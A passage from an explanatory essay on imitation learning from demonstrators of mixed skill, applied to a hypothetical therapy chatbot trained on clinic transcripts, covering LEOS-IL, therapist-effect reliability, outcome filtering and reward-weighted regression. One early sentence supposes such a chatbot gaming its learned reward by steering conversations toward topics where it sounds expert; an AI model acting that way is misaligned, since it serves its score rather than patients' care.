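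In the second, online stage, LEOS-IL trains a new policy in a simulator and rewards each action with −log(1 − *f*), where *f* is the action's score. A score of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.7, 0.9 gives 2.3 and 0.99 gives 4.6. The policy soon reaches situations that the demonstrators never faced, where the scores may be wrong, so LEOS-IL keeps retraining the scoring network. It treats the new policy's actions as bad examples and the demonstrators' highest-scoring actions as good ones, and it regularly updates the list of good ones. When the list stops changing much, LEOS-IL freezes it, because once the new policy is good, its actions look just like the good examples.

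Even perfect scores would not guarantee a good policy. Pan and colleagues prove that the reward leads to the good policy only under an extra condition, which rules out policies that gain by repeatedly returning to a few high-scoring situations. A therapy chatbot trained this way might learn to steer every conversation toward the topics where it sounds most like an expert.

### Results on simulated robots

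Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated robots. For each robot, they trained a program to move well, then used the finished program as the good policy and an early, clumsy version as the bad one. The six demonstrators were different mixtures of the two, with 5,000 recorded actions each. In a harder test, their expertise ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15. The table gives the scores for Ant, a four-legged walking robot.

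| | Expertise 0.10 to 0.90 | Expertise 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Good program | 6,766 | 6,766 |
| Bad program | 1,266 | 1,266 |
| Average of the data | 4,016 | 1,816 |
| Behavior cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 |

LEOS-IL did nearly as well as the good program in both tests, even when 90% of the recorded actions were bad. ILEED did about as well as ordinary cloning, presumably because the bad program doesn't act at random.

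The clone scored far below the mean score of the two programs, weighted by their share of the actions. Even when half of its examples were good, it performed little better than the bad program. Compounding errors are a likely reason, since one bad step can put the robot in a position that only the bad program had reached.

The comparison with cloning isn't quite fair, because LEOS-IL trains in the simulator and a clone does not. A better comparison is GAIL, an older method that also trains in the simulator but treats all demonstrators as experts. It scored 1,387 on the main Ant test, so simulator training alone doesn't explain LEOS-IL's advantage. The scores are also averages over the last five saved versions of each policy, so they can miss a good version from earlier in training. On a swimming task, cloning averaged 21 and LEOS-IL 305, but the clone's best saved version scored 329. Picking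 that version would require knowing the true scores.

When expertise varied widely, the first stage of LEOS-IL labeled more than 99.8% of actions correctly. When all demonstrators were poor, its precision (the share of actions labeled good that really were good) fell to between 43% and 79%, depending on the robot. Precision fell because bad actions, which made up most of the record in that test, contained almost no information about who was skilled. By the formula, a bad action had a 16% chance of coming from the best demonstrator and an 18% chance of coming from the worst.

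The second stage raised precision to between 88% and 99.9%, but Pan and colleagues had set the share of actions it would keep as good examples to the true share. On Ant, the first stage labeled about 5,900 actions as good when only 3,000 were, and the second stage then kept exactly the top 3,000. When the researchers set the share to 15% instead of the true 10%, the final score dropped from 5,932 to about 3,660, and at 20% it dropped to about 1,760. Setting the share too low did much less harm, so a clinic, which can't know what share of its therapists' replies are good, would have to guess low.

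The amount of practice would also be a problem. LEOS-IL ran 200 rounds of 15,000 steps, or 3 million steps. At 900 replies per patient, that is about 3,300 courses of therapy, many of them delivered by a policy that is still bad. A developer would have to use simulated patients, and the result would depend on how realistic they were.

### Which group is the good one?

LEOS-IL can sort actions into two groups but can't identify which group is good. Replacing every score *f* with 1 − *f* and every expertise level *α<sub>i</sub>* with 1 − *α<sub>i</sub>* leaves every probability *P*(*i* given *s*, *a*) unchanged. The same problem arises with the three raters, because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Raters who were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do.

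Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain a person's behavior by what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. They prove that any goal is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable account of how the person plans. For example, a therapist who changes the subject whenever a patient cries may want to calm patients and be good at it, or may want patients to face their grief and reliably do the opposite of what would help.

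Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the stranger ones, because reversing both the goal and the planning leaves the behavior unchanged and makes the explanation hardly any longer. More data doesn't help either, since the argument already assumes complete knowledge of how the person behaves. The missing information has to come from an assumption about what people want or how they make mistakes.

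Users of Dawid and Skene's model usually assume that raters are right more often than wrong. VILD and ILEED treat what demonstrators have in common as good and the scatter around it as bad. These assumptions are reasonable for competent groups, but they fail without warning when most people make the same mistake. In LEOS-IL, Pan and colleagues instead ask an expert to check five of the labels, and if most are wrong, they swap the two groups' labels. This lets LEOS-IL learn from data in which nine actions in ten are bad. One check worked about as well as five because the groups matched the true labels so closely.

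### Style and skill in therapy

In the robot tests, all six demonstrators used the same two programs, so they differed only in quality. Real therapists also differ in their favorite phrases, specialties and schools of therapy. A classifier could identify many of them by how they open a session, but LEOS-IL uses a single score to account for every difference between demonstrators.

Suppose half of a clinic's therapists practice cognitive behavioral therapy, with agendas and homework, and the other half practice psychodynamic therapy, with long silences and questions about childhood. The largest difference between the transcripts would probably be the school of therapy, so LEOS-IL's expertise scores would mostly reflect a therapist's school. How well the therapist works within that school would hardly affect the score. This is a serious risk because therapists differ much more in what they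 do than in how their patients fare.

LEOS-IL could make things worse because it rejects any solution in which the standard deviation of the demonstrators' expertise is below about two percentage points, and then restarts. If a clinic's therapists were that similar in skill, the algorithm would keep discarding the correct answer until it found some other difference between them.

Therapists can also be poor in different ways. One may talk too much, another may avoid conflict, and a third may forget what the patient said last week. These faults don't form a single bad policy that all therapists follow to different degrees. Assuming a single good policy is no safer, because two treatments can work equally well on their own and still fail when mixed.

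Expert labels would help less than they do with robots. Suppose the two groups that LEOS-IL finds differ mostly in style, so that 55% of replies in one group are good and 45% in the other. If an expert who is never wrong checked five replies, the clinic would still have a 41% chance of choosing the worse group. It would need about 270 checks to be 95% sure of choosing the better one. If the expert judged only 70% of replies correctly, it would need about 1,700. If the expert simply preferred one school of therapy, no number of checks would be enough.

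Clinicians disagree even about simpler judgments. In *ASA physical status classifications* (1978), 255 anesthesiologists used a standard scale to classify the health of ten hypothetical patients. On average they rated only 5.9 of the ten consistently, and four of the patients received a wide range of ratings. Clinicians would surely find it harder to agree on whether a therapist should have asked a question or stayed silent. A clinic could have several experts label the same replies and use Dawid and Skene's method to weight each expert's labels. This would correct for careless errors, but not for a mistaken belief that most of the experts share. Even if the experts agreed, that would not show that their labels measure skill, because the evidence that competence ratings predict results is weak.

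Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on therapy transcripts and checked the skill estimates against patients' outcomes. Such a check would need far less data than ranking individual therapists by their patients' outcomes, because the errors in individual therapists' results partly cancel out across the group. Suppose therapists account for only 1% of the variance in outcomes and inferred skill has a true correlation of 0.6 with their effectiveness. A test using 97 therapists with about 63 patients each would then detect the relationship about 97% of the time.

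## What is gained by copying only the best cases or clinicians?

Transcripts alone don't reliably show which therapists are skilled, so a clinic that wants to copy its better work has to look at patient outcomes. The simplest way to use them is filtered cloning. The clinic can filter by episode, keeping the courses of therapy in which patients improved most, whoever the therapist was. Or it can filter by demonstrator, keeping every case from the therapists whose patients had the best average outcomes, including the cases that went badly.

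Keeping only the best therapists' transcripts usually gains several times as much as keeping the same number of transcripts with the best outcomes, because a single outcome contains very little information about the therapist's skill.

### What makes an outcome noisy

Schiefele, Lutz and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of Therapist Effects in Practice-Based Psychotherapy Research*, combined eight datasets from the United States, Britain and Germany, covering 48,648 patients and 1,800 therapists. Differences between therapists accounted for 6.7% of the variance in outcomes, and differences among patients of the same therapist accounted for 87.1%.

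Much of that 87.1% comes from differences between patients that existed before therapy. How ill they were at the start explained about 25% of the variation in their final scores. Events outside therapy also affect the scores. A patient may find a new job or start taking an antidepressant in the same month therapy begins, and the questionnaire records the improvement but not its cause.

The questionnaire also adds error. For the questionnaires in these datasets, Schiefele and colleagues cite retest reliabilities (the correlation between scores when the same people answer twice) of roughly 0.78 to 0.90. If the retest reliability in the running example is 0.85 and patients' PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 6 points, the error in one score has an SD of 2.3 points. A change score contains two such errors, with a combined SD of 3.3 points. They account for about 30% of the variance in change if change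 also has an SD of 6 points.

These errors also produce regression to the mean. At a clinic where the average first score is 12, patients who score 22 would average about 20.5 if they answered the same questions again a few days later, an improvement of 1.5 points without any treatment. People also tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, which adds to the effect. A filter that keeps the largest improvements therefore favors patients whose first score was unusually high.

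### How many patients it takes to judge a therapist

Averaging over many patients reduces the noise. If *ρ* is the therapist effect and *n* is the number of patients per therapist, the reliability of a therapist's average result is

$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured averages that reflects real differences between therapists rather than luck. With a therapist effect of 5%, a clinic needs 76 patients per therapist to reach a reliability of 0.8. With an effect of 1%, it needs 396. A therapist with 60 new patients a year would take more than six years to see that many.

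Few therapists have records that long. The median therapist at Goldberg's counseling center had 19 patients. With that many patients, reliability is 0.50 if the therapist effect is 5%, but only 0.16 if it is 1%, which is about the size found there.

We can check the formula against data from Schiefele and colleagues. They could not reliably distinguish 75.7% of their 1,800 therapists from the average, while 225 were reliably better and 212 reliably worse. The average therapist had 27 patients, which gives a reliability of 0.66. At that reliability, about 16% of therapists should differ reliably from the average. The actual figure was 24%, perhaps because the largest dataset had a therapist effect of 10.2%.

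Schiefele and colleagues also recommend about 1,200 patients, such as 40 therapists with 30 patients each or 300 therapists with four each. This advice is for researchers estimating the size of the therapist effect. It is poorly suited to ranking therapists in a clinic, because with four patients each, the reliability of a therapist's average would be only 0.22, even with a therapist effect of 6.7%.

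A clinic that chooses the therapists with the highest raw averages will also tend to choose those with few patients, because their averages vary most. The clinic can correct for this by multiplying each therapist's lead over the average by its reliability. Suppose one therapist's five patients improved by 4 points more than average, and another therapist's 100 patients by 2 points more. With a therapist effect of 5%, the best estimates of their true leads are 0.8 and 1.7 points, so the clinic should copy the second therapist.

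### The best episodes or the best therapists?

The gain from each filter follows from a few assumptions. Therapists' skill and patients' outcomes follow bell curves, the clinic assigns patients at random, and there are many therapists with equal caseloads. All variation among one therapist's patients is noise, unrelated to how well the therapist worked. If the clinic keeps the top share of episodes or therapists, the average skill in the data it keeps rises by

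$$\text{by episode: } \rho \, i \qquad\qquad \text{by therapist: } \sqrt{\rho R_n} \; i$$

measured in SDs of outcome. Here *i* is how far the selected part of a bell curve lies above the mean on average, which is 1.755 SDs for the top 10%. The table also gives the gains in PHQ-9 points, with an SD of 6.

| What the clinic keeps | Therapist effect 5% | Therapist effect 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of episodes | 0.09 SD (0.5 points) | 0.02 SD (0.1 points) |
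| Top 10% of therapists, judged on 19 patients each | 0.28 SD (1.7 points) | 0.07 SD (0.4 points) |
| Top 10% of therapists, judged on 100 patients each | 0.36 SD (2.2 points) | 0.12 SD (0.7 points) |
| Top 10% of therapists, if their true skill were known | 0.39 SD (2.4 points) | 0.18 SD (1.1 points) |

Filtering by episode is equivalent to judging each therapist on one patient, and the two formulas agree when *n* is 1. With a therapist effect of 5%, a therapist one SD better than average gets about 14% of their cases into the top tenth, and a therapist one SD worse gets about 6%. Many of the selected transcripts therefore come from weak therapists whose patients happened to do well. A stricter cutoff helps little. Keeping only the best 1% of episodes raises average skill by 0.13 SD, less than half of what the clinic gains by keeping the best 10% of therapists judged on 19 patients each.

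Patients in the top 10% of episodes improved by about 10.5 points more than the average patient, but only half a point of that comes from having better therapists. A developer who expected a model trained on these episodes to match their outcomes would be badly disappointed. When the clinic instead selects therapists by the outcomes of 100 patients each, the selected therapists' patients improved by 2.6 points more than average, and 2.2 points of that comes from having better therapists.

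### When a therapist's own cases vary in quality

Not all variation within a therapist's caseload is noise. A therapist may prepare well for one patient and badly for another, or use a method that suits one problem but not the next. Filtering by episode can separate a therapist's better cases from the worse ones, which filtering by therapist cannot do.

Let *κ* be the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from therapists doing better or worse work in particular cases than their own average. If the transcripts show what they did differently, and a clone can copy it, the gain from filtering by episode becomes (*ρ* + *κ*) × *i*, while the gain from filtering by therapist hardly changes. With 100 patients per therapist, filtering by episode gains more once *κ* exceeds about 15% if the therapist effect *ρ* is 5%, or about 6% if it is 1%.

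Nobody knows *κ* in general, but *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) measured one part of it. The study pooled five trials in which 30 therapists each delivered both cognitive behavioral and psychodynamic therapy, to 492 depressed patients in all. The two treatments worked equally well on average, but 14 of the therapists got better results with one treatment than the other, by 0.21 to 0.65 SD.

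If each therapist's patients divide evenly between the treatments, the study's estimate implies that these personal strengths account for roughly 8% of the variance in outcomes. That figure is very uncertain, with a range of about 2% to 26%, and about 30% of the patients had no final depression score. At 8%, filtering by therapist would still do better if the therapist effect is 5%, but not if it is 1%.

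In this case the clinic can do better than either filter because it knows which treatment each patient received. It can average each therapist's results separately for the two treatments and copy each therapist only in the treatment they do well. Filtering by episode makes sense mainly when the clinic can't tell in advance what separates a therapist's good cases from the bad ones.

### Easy patients

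The calculations so far assume that therapists see similar patients. If they don't, a filter may select easy patients instead of skilled therapists. In the datasets of Schiefele and colleagues, differences between therapists accounted for an average of 4.3% of the variance in patients' initial severity, and for 11.3% in one German dataset. Therapists thus differed about as much in their patients' initial severity as they usually do in results.

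Initial severity explained about 25% of the variation in final scores, so these differences in case mix would create a spurious therapist effect of about 1.1% in unadjusted final scores. This is a minor problem if the real effect is 5%, but if it is 1%, about half of the lasting differences between therapists' averages would come from their patients, and more data would not remove this bias.

The usual remedy is to predict each patient's outcome from what the clinic knew at intake, then rank therapists by how much better their patients did than predicted. Patients may still differ in ways the clinic didn't record, such as how much support they have at home. Randomly assigning patients to therapists is the best protection against those differences.

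Keeping only the episodes with the best outcomes affects which patients remain in the data, even when every therapist has the same case mix. Selecting for low final scores favors people who were never very ill. The model is given each patient's initial score, so it won't necessarily treat a severe case like a mild one, but it may have few severe cases to learn from. Requiring a 10-point improvement instead excludes the mildest cases, because a patient who starts at 8 can't improve by 10.

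A subtler problem arises when the therapist sees something that the transcript omits. For example, therapists may suggest meeting every other week mostly when a patient looks and sounds well. Many successful episodes will contain this suggestion, even though it did not cause the success. A clone trained on those episodes may suggest fewer sessions to patients who need more.

### Missing patients and competing outcomes

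Missing scores also limit a clinic's ability to filter by outcome. At a large Dutch mental health facility with 68 therapists and 5,582 clients, the average therapist lacked a symptom change score for 38% of their clients, and one therapist lacked it for 61%. Patients who quit often leave no final score, so the record omits many of the failures.

Clients' scores improved by about 0.9 SD in both of two groups of therapists at the facility. But about 22% of clients dropped out in the group of 26 therapists, compared with 7% in the group of 15. Sorting therapists by their observed results exaggerates such gaps, but some of the difference is probably real, since differences between therapists there accounted for 4.7% of the variation in dropout and 2.6% of the variation in symptom change.

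In a hypothetical comparison, therapists C and D have those two dropout rates, 22% and 7%. C's patients improve by 7 points if they finish, and D's by 6.7. Patients who quit improve by 6 points less, about the gap that Saxon and colleagues found. A filter that uses only completed cases would copy C, even though the average improvement across all patients is 5.7 points for C and 6.3 for D.

Filling in missing scores with the last available questionnaire would reduce this error, though some people quit because they feel better. The clinic could also rank therapists on several outcomes, but it would have to decide how much a point on the symptom scale counts compared with keeping a patient in treatment. At the Dutch facility, therapists' results on symptoms, dropout, referrals, length of treatment and satisfaction were at most weakly correlated, so the top 10% on one measure would mostly be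 different therapists from the top 10% on another.

### Strengths by problem area

A therapist may also get better results with some problems than with others. According to an article from the Society of Clinical Psychology, a therapist's past results with a problem such as depression or substance use predict their later results with that problem.

*Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual* (Constantino, Boswell and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial that used such records at six community clinics in Cleveland, Ohio. The researchers first used patients' questionnaires to classify each therapist as effective, neutral or ineffective in 12 areas, including depression, sleep and substance use. They then randomly assigned new patients either to a therapist whose record suited their problems or to one chosen in the clinic's usual way, for example based on who had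 an opening. Neither patients nor therapists knew which method had been used, and the therapists worked as they normally would.

Matched patients improved more, by 0.75 SD in general impairment, 0.50 SD in distress and 0.60 SD in their worst problem. These effects are very large for a change only in which therapist each patient sees, and surprisingly so given that each classification rested on an average of 28 past cases. By the reliability formula, 28 patients give a reliability of 0.60 if the therapist effect in an area is 5%, and 0.22 if it is 1%.

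The trial may overstate the benefit. It analyzed only 218 of the 288 randomized patients, leaving out those who withdrew or gave no answers after the first questionnaire. *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed 206 of the patients, controlling for severity and the share of each therapist's patients with substance or violence problems. In most versions of that analysis, the final difference in impairment was about 0.35 points, or 0.4 of the patients' standard deviation at the start.

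Matching mostly meant avoiding therapists with poor records. Only 9% of matched patients saw a therapist who was effective in all three of the patient's worst areas and ineffective in none of the others. Another 59% saw a therapist with no relevant strength but no area of weakness. These patients still did better than unmatched patients, by 0.75 SD on general impairment, while patients with the best kind of match did better by 1.25 SD.

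If matching works by using therapists' uneven records, it should help most when a therapist has both strengths and weaknesses. Coyne and colleagues found this pattern for distress but not for general impairment. On distress, the final advantage for matched patients was 1.11 SD with such therapists and 0.13 SD with other therapists. The counts of therapists are also inconsistent. Coyne and colleagues classify 31 therapists as having at least one strength and one weakness, but they also report that 56% of the trial's 48 therapists had no weakness, which leaves at most 21 who could have both.

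The trial suggests that filtered cloning should rank therapists separately for each problem, so the invented clinic would copy A for panic and B for grief. The drawback is that each ranking uses fewer patients. Suppose every therapist has 100 patients spread evenly over five problem areas, and therapists account for 5% of the variance within each area. Keeping the top 10% in each area then gains 0.28 SD. A single overall ranking would gain 0.36 SD if each therapist is equally skilled in every area, but only 0.13 SD if skill in one area is unrelated to skill in another.

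A clinic can't avoid this drawback by asking therapists what they are good at. In the trial, therapists overestimated themselves in about six of the 12 areas on average. *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* describes related work in which therapists who consistently overestimated their effectiveness had patients with worse results.

### What filtering costs in data

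Every filter discards examples, and a clone trained on a tenth of the record may be less fluent and make more mistakes in unusual situations. Keeping only the top 10% of therapists raises average skill by at most 0.36 SD under the assumptions above, so a loss of that size from training on less data would cancel the gain. A milder filter reduces both the risk and the gain. Dropping only the worst 10% of therapists, judged on 100 patients each, raises average skill by 0.04 SD if the therapist effect is 5%.

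Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this tradeoff with hospital doctors' orders, such as the tests and drugs a doctor requests when admitting a patient. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared patients' 30-day death rate with the expected rate, using 2010 to 2013 records from an academic hospital. They classed 397 clinicians as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. They then trained algorithms to recommend orders, using records of either the low-mortality clinicians' patients or all clinicians' patients.

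The algorithms trained on all clinicians did as well as or better than those trained on the low-mortality group. For six common diagnoses, the researchers scored how well each algorithm ranked the orders that clinical guidelines recommend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The algorithms trained on all clinicians scored 0.86 to 0.91, those trained on the low-mortality group scored 0.79 to 0.84, and the hospital's own hand-written order lists scored 0.65 to 0.77. The ranking of these three sources was the same when the researchers compared the suggestions with actual orders for patients who had done better than expected.

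After matching on patient characteristics, however, the group of all clinicians had 5,230 patients and the low-mortality group had 1,046. The larger group may have done better simply because it had five times as much data. Wang and colleagues describe the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance: a selected group may be closer to the ideal, but a small sample gives a less precise estimate of what its clinicians do. Combining many clinicians' orders may also have removed scattered individual errors, as the votes described earlier do. And agreement with guidelines doesn't guarantee better survival, so the study doesn't show which set of suggestions would help patients more.

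### Exact checks in mathematics and code

Filtering by episode works much better where someone can check success exactly. For example, a computer can run a program against its tests or check a formal proof line by line. If a model solves 30% of the problems and the developer keeps only the solutions that pass, essentially all the kept solutions are correct, except for programs that pass incomplete tests by accident.

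Filtering by outcome helps far less in therapy than in code, where the test result depends on the program alone. A patient's recovery depends mostly on things other than how well the treatment was conducted. Suppose that half of all courses of treatment are well conducted, and that patients recover in 55% of those and 45% of the others. Keeping only the recoveries raises the share of well-conducted cases from 50% to 55%.

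Keeping only correct solutions favors easy problems, even when the check for correctness is perfect. If a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, then 90% of the kept solutions are to easy problems. A developer can correct this by letting the model try each hard problem many more times and keeping equal numbers of correct solutions to easy and hard problems, but a clinic can't treat the same patient repeatedly from the same starting point.

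### Choosing robot demonstrations

Robotics lies between these cases. Success is usually easy to see, but it doesn't show which demonstrations are worth copying. In the setting of *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), every demonstration ends with the robot completing its task, so a filter on success would remove nothing. Some of these demonstrations may still make a clone worse, for instance by teaching a strategy that the clone can't carry out reliably.

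CUPID scores each demonstration by its effect on the trained clone. It first trains a clone on all the demonstrations and has the robot attempt the task several times, giving each attempt a result *R* of 1 for success and −1 for failure. It then estimates how the clone's average result would change if a demonstration *ξ* counted slightly more in training:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

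The average is over attempts *τ*, each *H* steps long. *I* estimates how much the log-probability that the clone takes action *a*′ in state *s*′ would rise if the recorded action *a* in state *s* were given more weight. A demonstration therefore gains credit for making the actions in successful attempts more likely and loses credit for making the actions in failed attempts more likely.

On a standard set of simulated tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the data, chosen by CUPID, could match the best existing results. Agia and colleagues also found that choosing demonstrations by general measures of quality was sometimes worse than choosing them at random.

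A clinic could use the same formula, but each attempt would require the unfiltered clone to treat a patient, and each result would be as noisy as any other therapy outcome. The clinic would need many patients to estimate even a moderate effect, and the effect of one transcript among thousands would be tiny.

Other methods need no test runs. *TUCO* (2026) reviews robot data curation and distinguishes methods that judge a demonstration by its own properties from those that judge its usefulness for a particular task or policy. *Learning from the Best* (2026) takes the first approach, ranking demonstrations by how smooth the movement is. On one simulated task, training on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations gave a 16% higher success rate than training on all 300. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the frequencies in a recorded motion to detect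 the inefficient control typical of beginners, and finds that using this measure improves cloning on simulated and real robots.

These measures work because jerky movement is a visible sign of poor control. Therapy has no known equivalent, since almost none of the characteristics researchers have tested predict how much patients improve. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores recorded actions by how much they help a model predict a separate set of validation demonstrations. This removed failed attempts from robot data. A clinic could try the same method, using a small set of sessions from therapists with long records of good results for validation. It could then use the rest of its archive without ranking every therapist. But sessions that resemble the validation sessions in style would also score well, whether or not they helped the patient.

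## What is gained by weighting cases by their outcomes?

A filter discards every patient below a cutoff and gives the rest equal weight. Outcome-weighted cloning keeps every case and gives more weight to those with better outcomes. If the clinic knew how much each action helps, this weighting could move a clone as far toward the best actions of the clinic's therapists as the developer wanted. But with raw therapy outcomes as weights, it does no better than a filter.

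### Reward-weighted regression

The method comes from robotics. A robot arm often has more joints than it needs for a given hand movement, so many different motor commands can produce that movement. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted an arm to learn the best-scoring of these commands. The arm tries randomly varied commands and immediately gets a score for each. It then refits its policy to its own past commands, with more weight on those that scored better, and repeats the process. A simulated arm with three joints learned nearly optimal commands in about two hours of practice.

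Applied to a clinic's record, the method adds a weight to each term of the cloning objective:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(\frac{Y_k}{\beta}\right) \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here *Y<sub>k</sub>* is the outcome of the episode that contains reply *k*, and *β* sets how steeply the weight rises with the outcome. If *β* is 6 points on the PHQ-9, a patient who improved by 12 points counts 2.7 times as much as one who improved by 6. If *β* is 3 points, the first patient counts 7.4 times as much.

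### The policy that the weights aim for

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, replaced the outcome in the exponent with the advantage. They derived the weights by looking for the policy that improves most on the demonstrators without moving far from them. Let *μ* be the demonstrators' pooled policy and *A*(*s*, *a*) the advantage of action *a* in state *s*. In each state, the goal is to maximize

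$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

The first term is the expected gain over the demonstrators, and the second is a penalty for behaving differently from them. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't gain anything. This means that *A*(*s*, *a*) − *β* log(*π*/*μ*) must be the same for every action, and solving for *π* gives

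$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The record already contains each action as often as the demonstrators chose it, so cloning with weights of exp(*A*/*β*) leads to this policy.

Suppose that in situations where proposing the activity diary is worth 0.3 points more than therapists' usual behavior, they propose it 20% of the time. Their other replies must then be worth 0.075 points less than usual on average. If those replies are all equally good, the new policy proposes the diary 27% of the time when *β* is 1 point, 47% when it is 0.3 and 91% when it is 0.1. A very large *β* gives ordinary cloning, and a *β* near zero gives a policy that always picks the best action the demonstrators ever take. An action that no therapist takes has zero probability at any *β*.

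A small *β* is risky even when the advantages are correct, because the advantages depend on how treatment continues. A policy that behaves very differently will reach different situations and give different replies later.

Peng and colleagues also cover data from a mixture of policies, like the data from a clinic with many therapists. The right value function for a given state is an average over the policies, weighted by how often each one reaches that state. They fit this average directly because a separate value function for each policy could be very inaccurate when there is little data from each policy.

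### Filtering as all-or-nothing weighting

Filtered cloning is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that a clone trained on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on its expected reward, if the reward is 1 for episodes that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. The bound loosens as the clone's behavior diverges from the demonstrators', so filtering improves on them but may produce a policy much worse than the best one.

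In one example, the left lever pays out half the time and the right lever always does. A demonstrator who picks between them at random wins 3/4 of the time. All the losses come from the left lever, so discarding them leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A policy cloned from the remaining cases therefore pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of the time. The best policy always pulls the right lever and wins every time.

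Qin and Springenberg's remedy weights each kept case by the ratio of the current model's probability of it to the original clone's. As the model shifts toward the right-hand lever, cases with that lever gain weight and shift it further, until it never pulls the left-hand one. This works because many cases share the same two actions. In therapy, every transcript is different and its ratio is a product of hundreds of factors, so a few transcripts could end up with almost all the weight. Qin and Springenberg limit the ratios to prevent this, which also limits how far the model can move.

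They also tested weighting on three simulated walking and running robots, using data of mixed quality from a program that was still learning. The table gives the average score across the three robots, on a scale where 100 is about expert level.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 27 |
| AWAC, an advantage-weighted method | 35 |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 60 |
| Best 10%, with more weight on the better ones | 63 |
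| The same, with the ratios described above | 67 |
| IQL, which learns a value function | 71 |

Most of the gain came from the filter, and the weights added a little. AWAC's low score suggests that weighting by advantage doesn't automatically beat filtering. These simulated robots have almost no randomness, so a high score nearly always means the program acted well.

### What noise does to the weights

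The price of unequal weights is that a few cases come to dominate the data. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate. As a share of all *N* cases, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{N \sum_k w_k^2} \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}\right)$$

The expression on the right holds for a large record when the weights are exp(*Y*/*β*) and the outcomes are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. It follows from the mean weight, which contains the factor exp(*σ*²/(2*β*²)), and the mean squared weight, which contains exp(2*σ*²/*β*²).

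The benefit depends on how much better one action is than another. Suppose therapists use two replies equally often, and one of them improves the final outcome by 0.1*σ*. In the running example, that is 0.6 points, twice the effect of the diary.

| *β* | Effective share of the data | Better reply : worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2*σ* | 78% | 51 : 49 |
| *σ* | 37% | 52 : 48 |
| *σ*/2 | 2% | 55 : 45 |
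| *σ*/3 | 0.01% | 57 : 43 |
| *σ*/22 | Almost nothing | 90 : 10 |

At *β* = *σ*/2, weighting reduces a clinic's 10,000 recorded courses of therapy to the equivalent of roughly 180, and the clone chooses the better reply only 55% of the time. At *β* = *σ*/22, nearly all the weight would fall on the one or two patients who improved most. The clone would copy whatever their therapists happened to do, so it wouldn't reach 90:10 in practice.

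Exponential weights also don't use noisy data more efficiently than a filter. Under the assumptions used earlier for filtering, weighting individual episodes raises the average skill of the therapists in the data by *ρσ*/*β*, in SDs of outcome. With a therapist effect of 5% and *β* = *σ*/2, average skill rises by 0.10 SD. A filter that kept the same effective share of the data, the best 1.8% of episodes, would raise it by 0.12 SD.

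Peng and colleagues cap the weights, a common precaution, because very large weights can disrupt training. At *β* = *σ*/2, a case with an outcome three SDs above average gets 403 times the weight of an average one. Capping the ratio at 20 would give every case more than 1.5 SDs above average the same weight. This preserves more of the data but makes the method more like a filter.

### Why raw outcomes favor gambles

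Noise does more than waste data. Weighting by raw outcomes also favors actions whose results vary widely, because the exponential rewards a very good result more than it penalizes an equally bad one. If an action's outcomes have mean *m* and standard deviation *σ<sub>a</sub>*, its average weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{Y}{\beta}\right)\right] = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[m + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\beta}\right]\right)$$

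The second term in the brackets is a bonus for variability, and it grows as *β* shrinks.

Suppose a steady treatment improves scores by 6 points on average with an SD of 5, and a more confrontational one improves them by 5 points with an SD of 7. If therapists use both equally often, a clone weighted with *β* = 6 chooses the confrontational treatment 54% of the time. With the stronger weighting of *β* = 3, it does so 73% of the time, which makes the clone worse. Filtering also favors the confrontational treatment, since keeping only patients who improved by at least 14 points would keep 5% of the steady cases and 10% of the confrontational ones.

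### Baselines and averages

Part of the variation in outcomes is predictable before treatment starts, and a clinic can remove it by subtracting a baseline, which is each patient's expected improvement. For instance, one patient is expected to improve by 10 points and improves by 9, while another is expected to improve by 2 and improves by 4. With *β* = 6, raw outcomes give the first patient 2.3 times the weight of the second. Subtracting the baseline gives the second patient 1.6 times the weight of the first. Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial to their method's performance.

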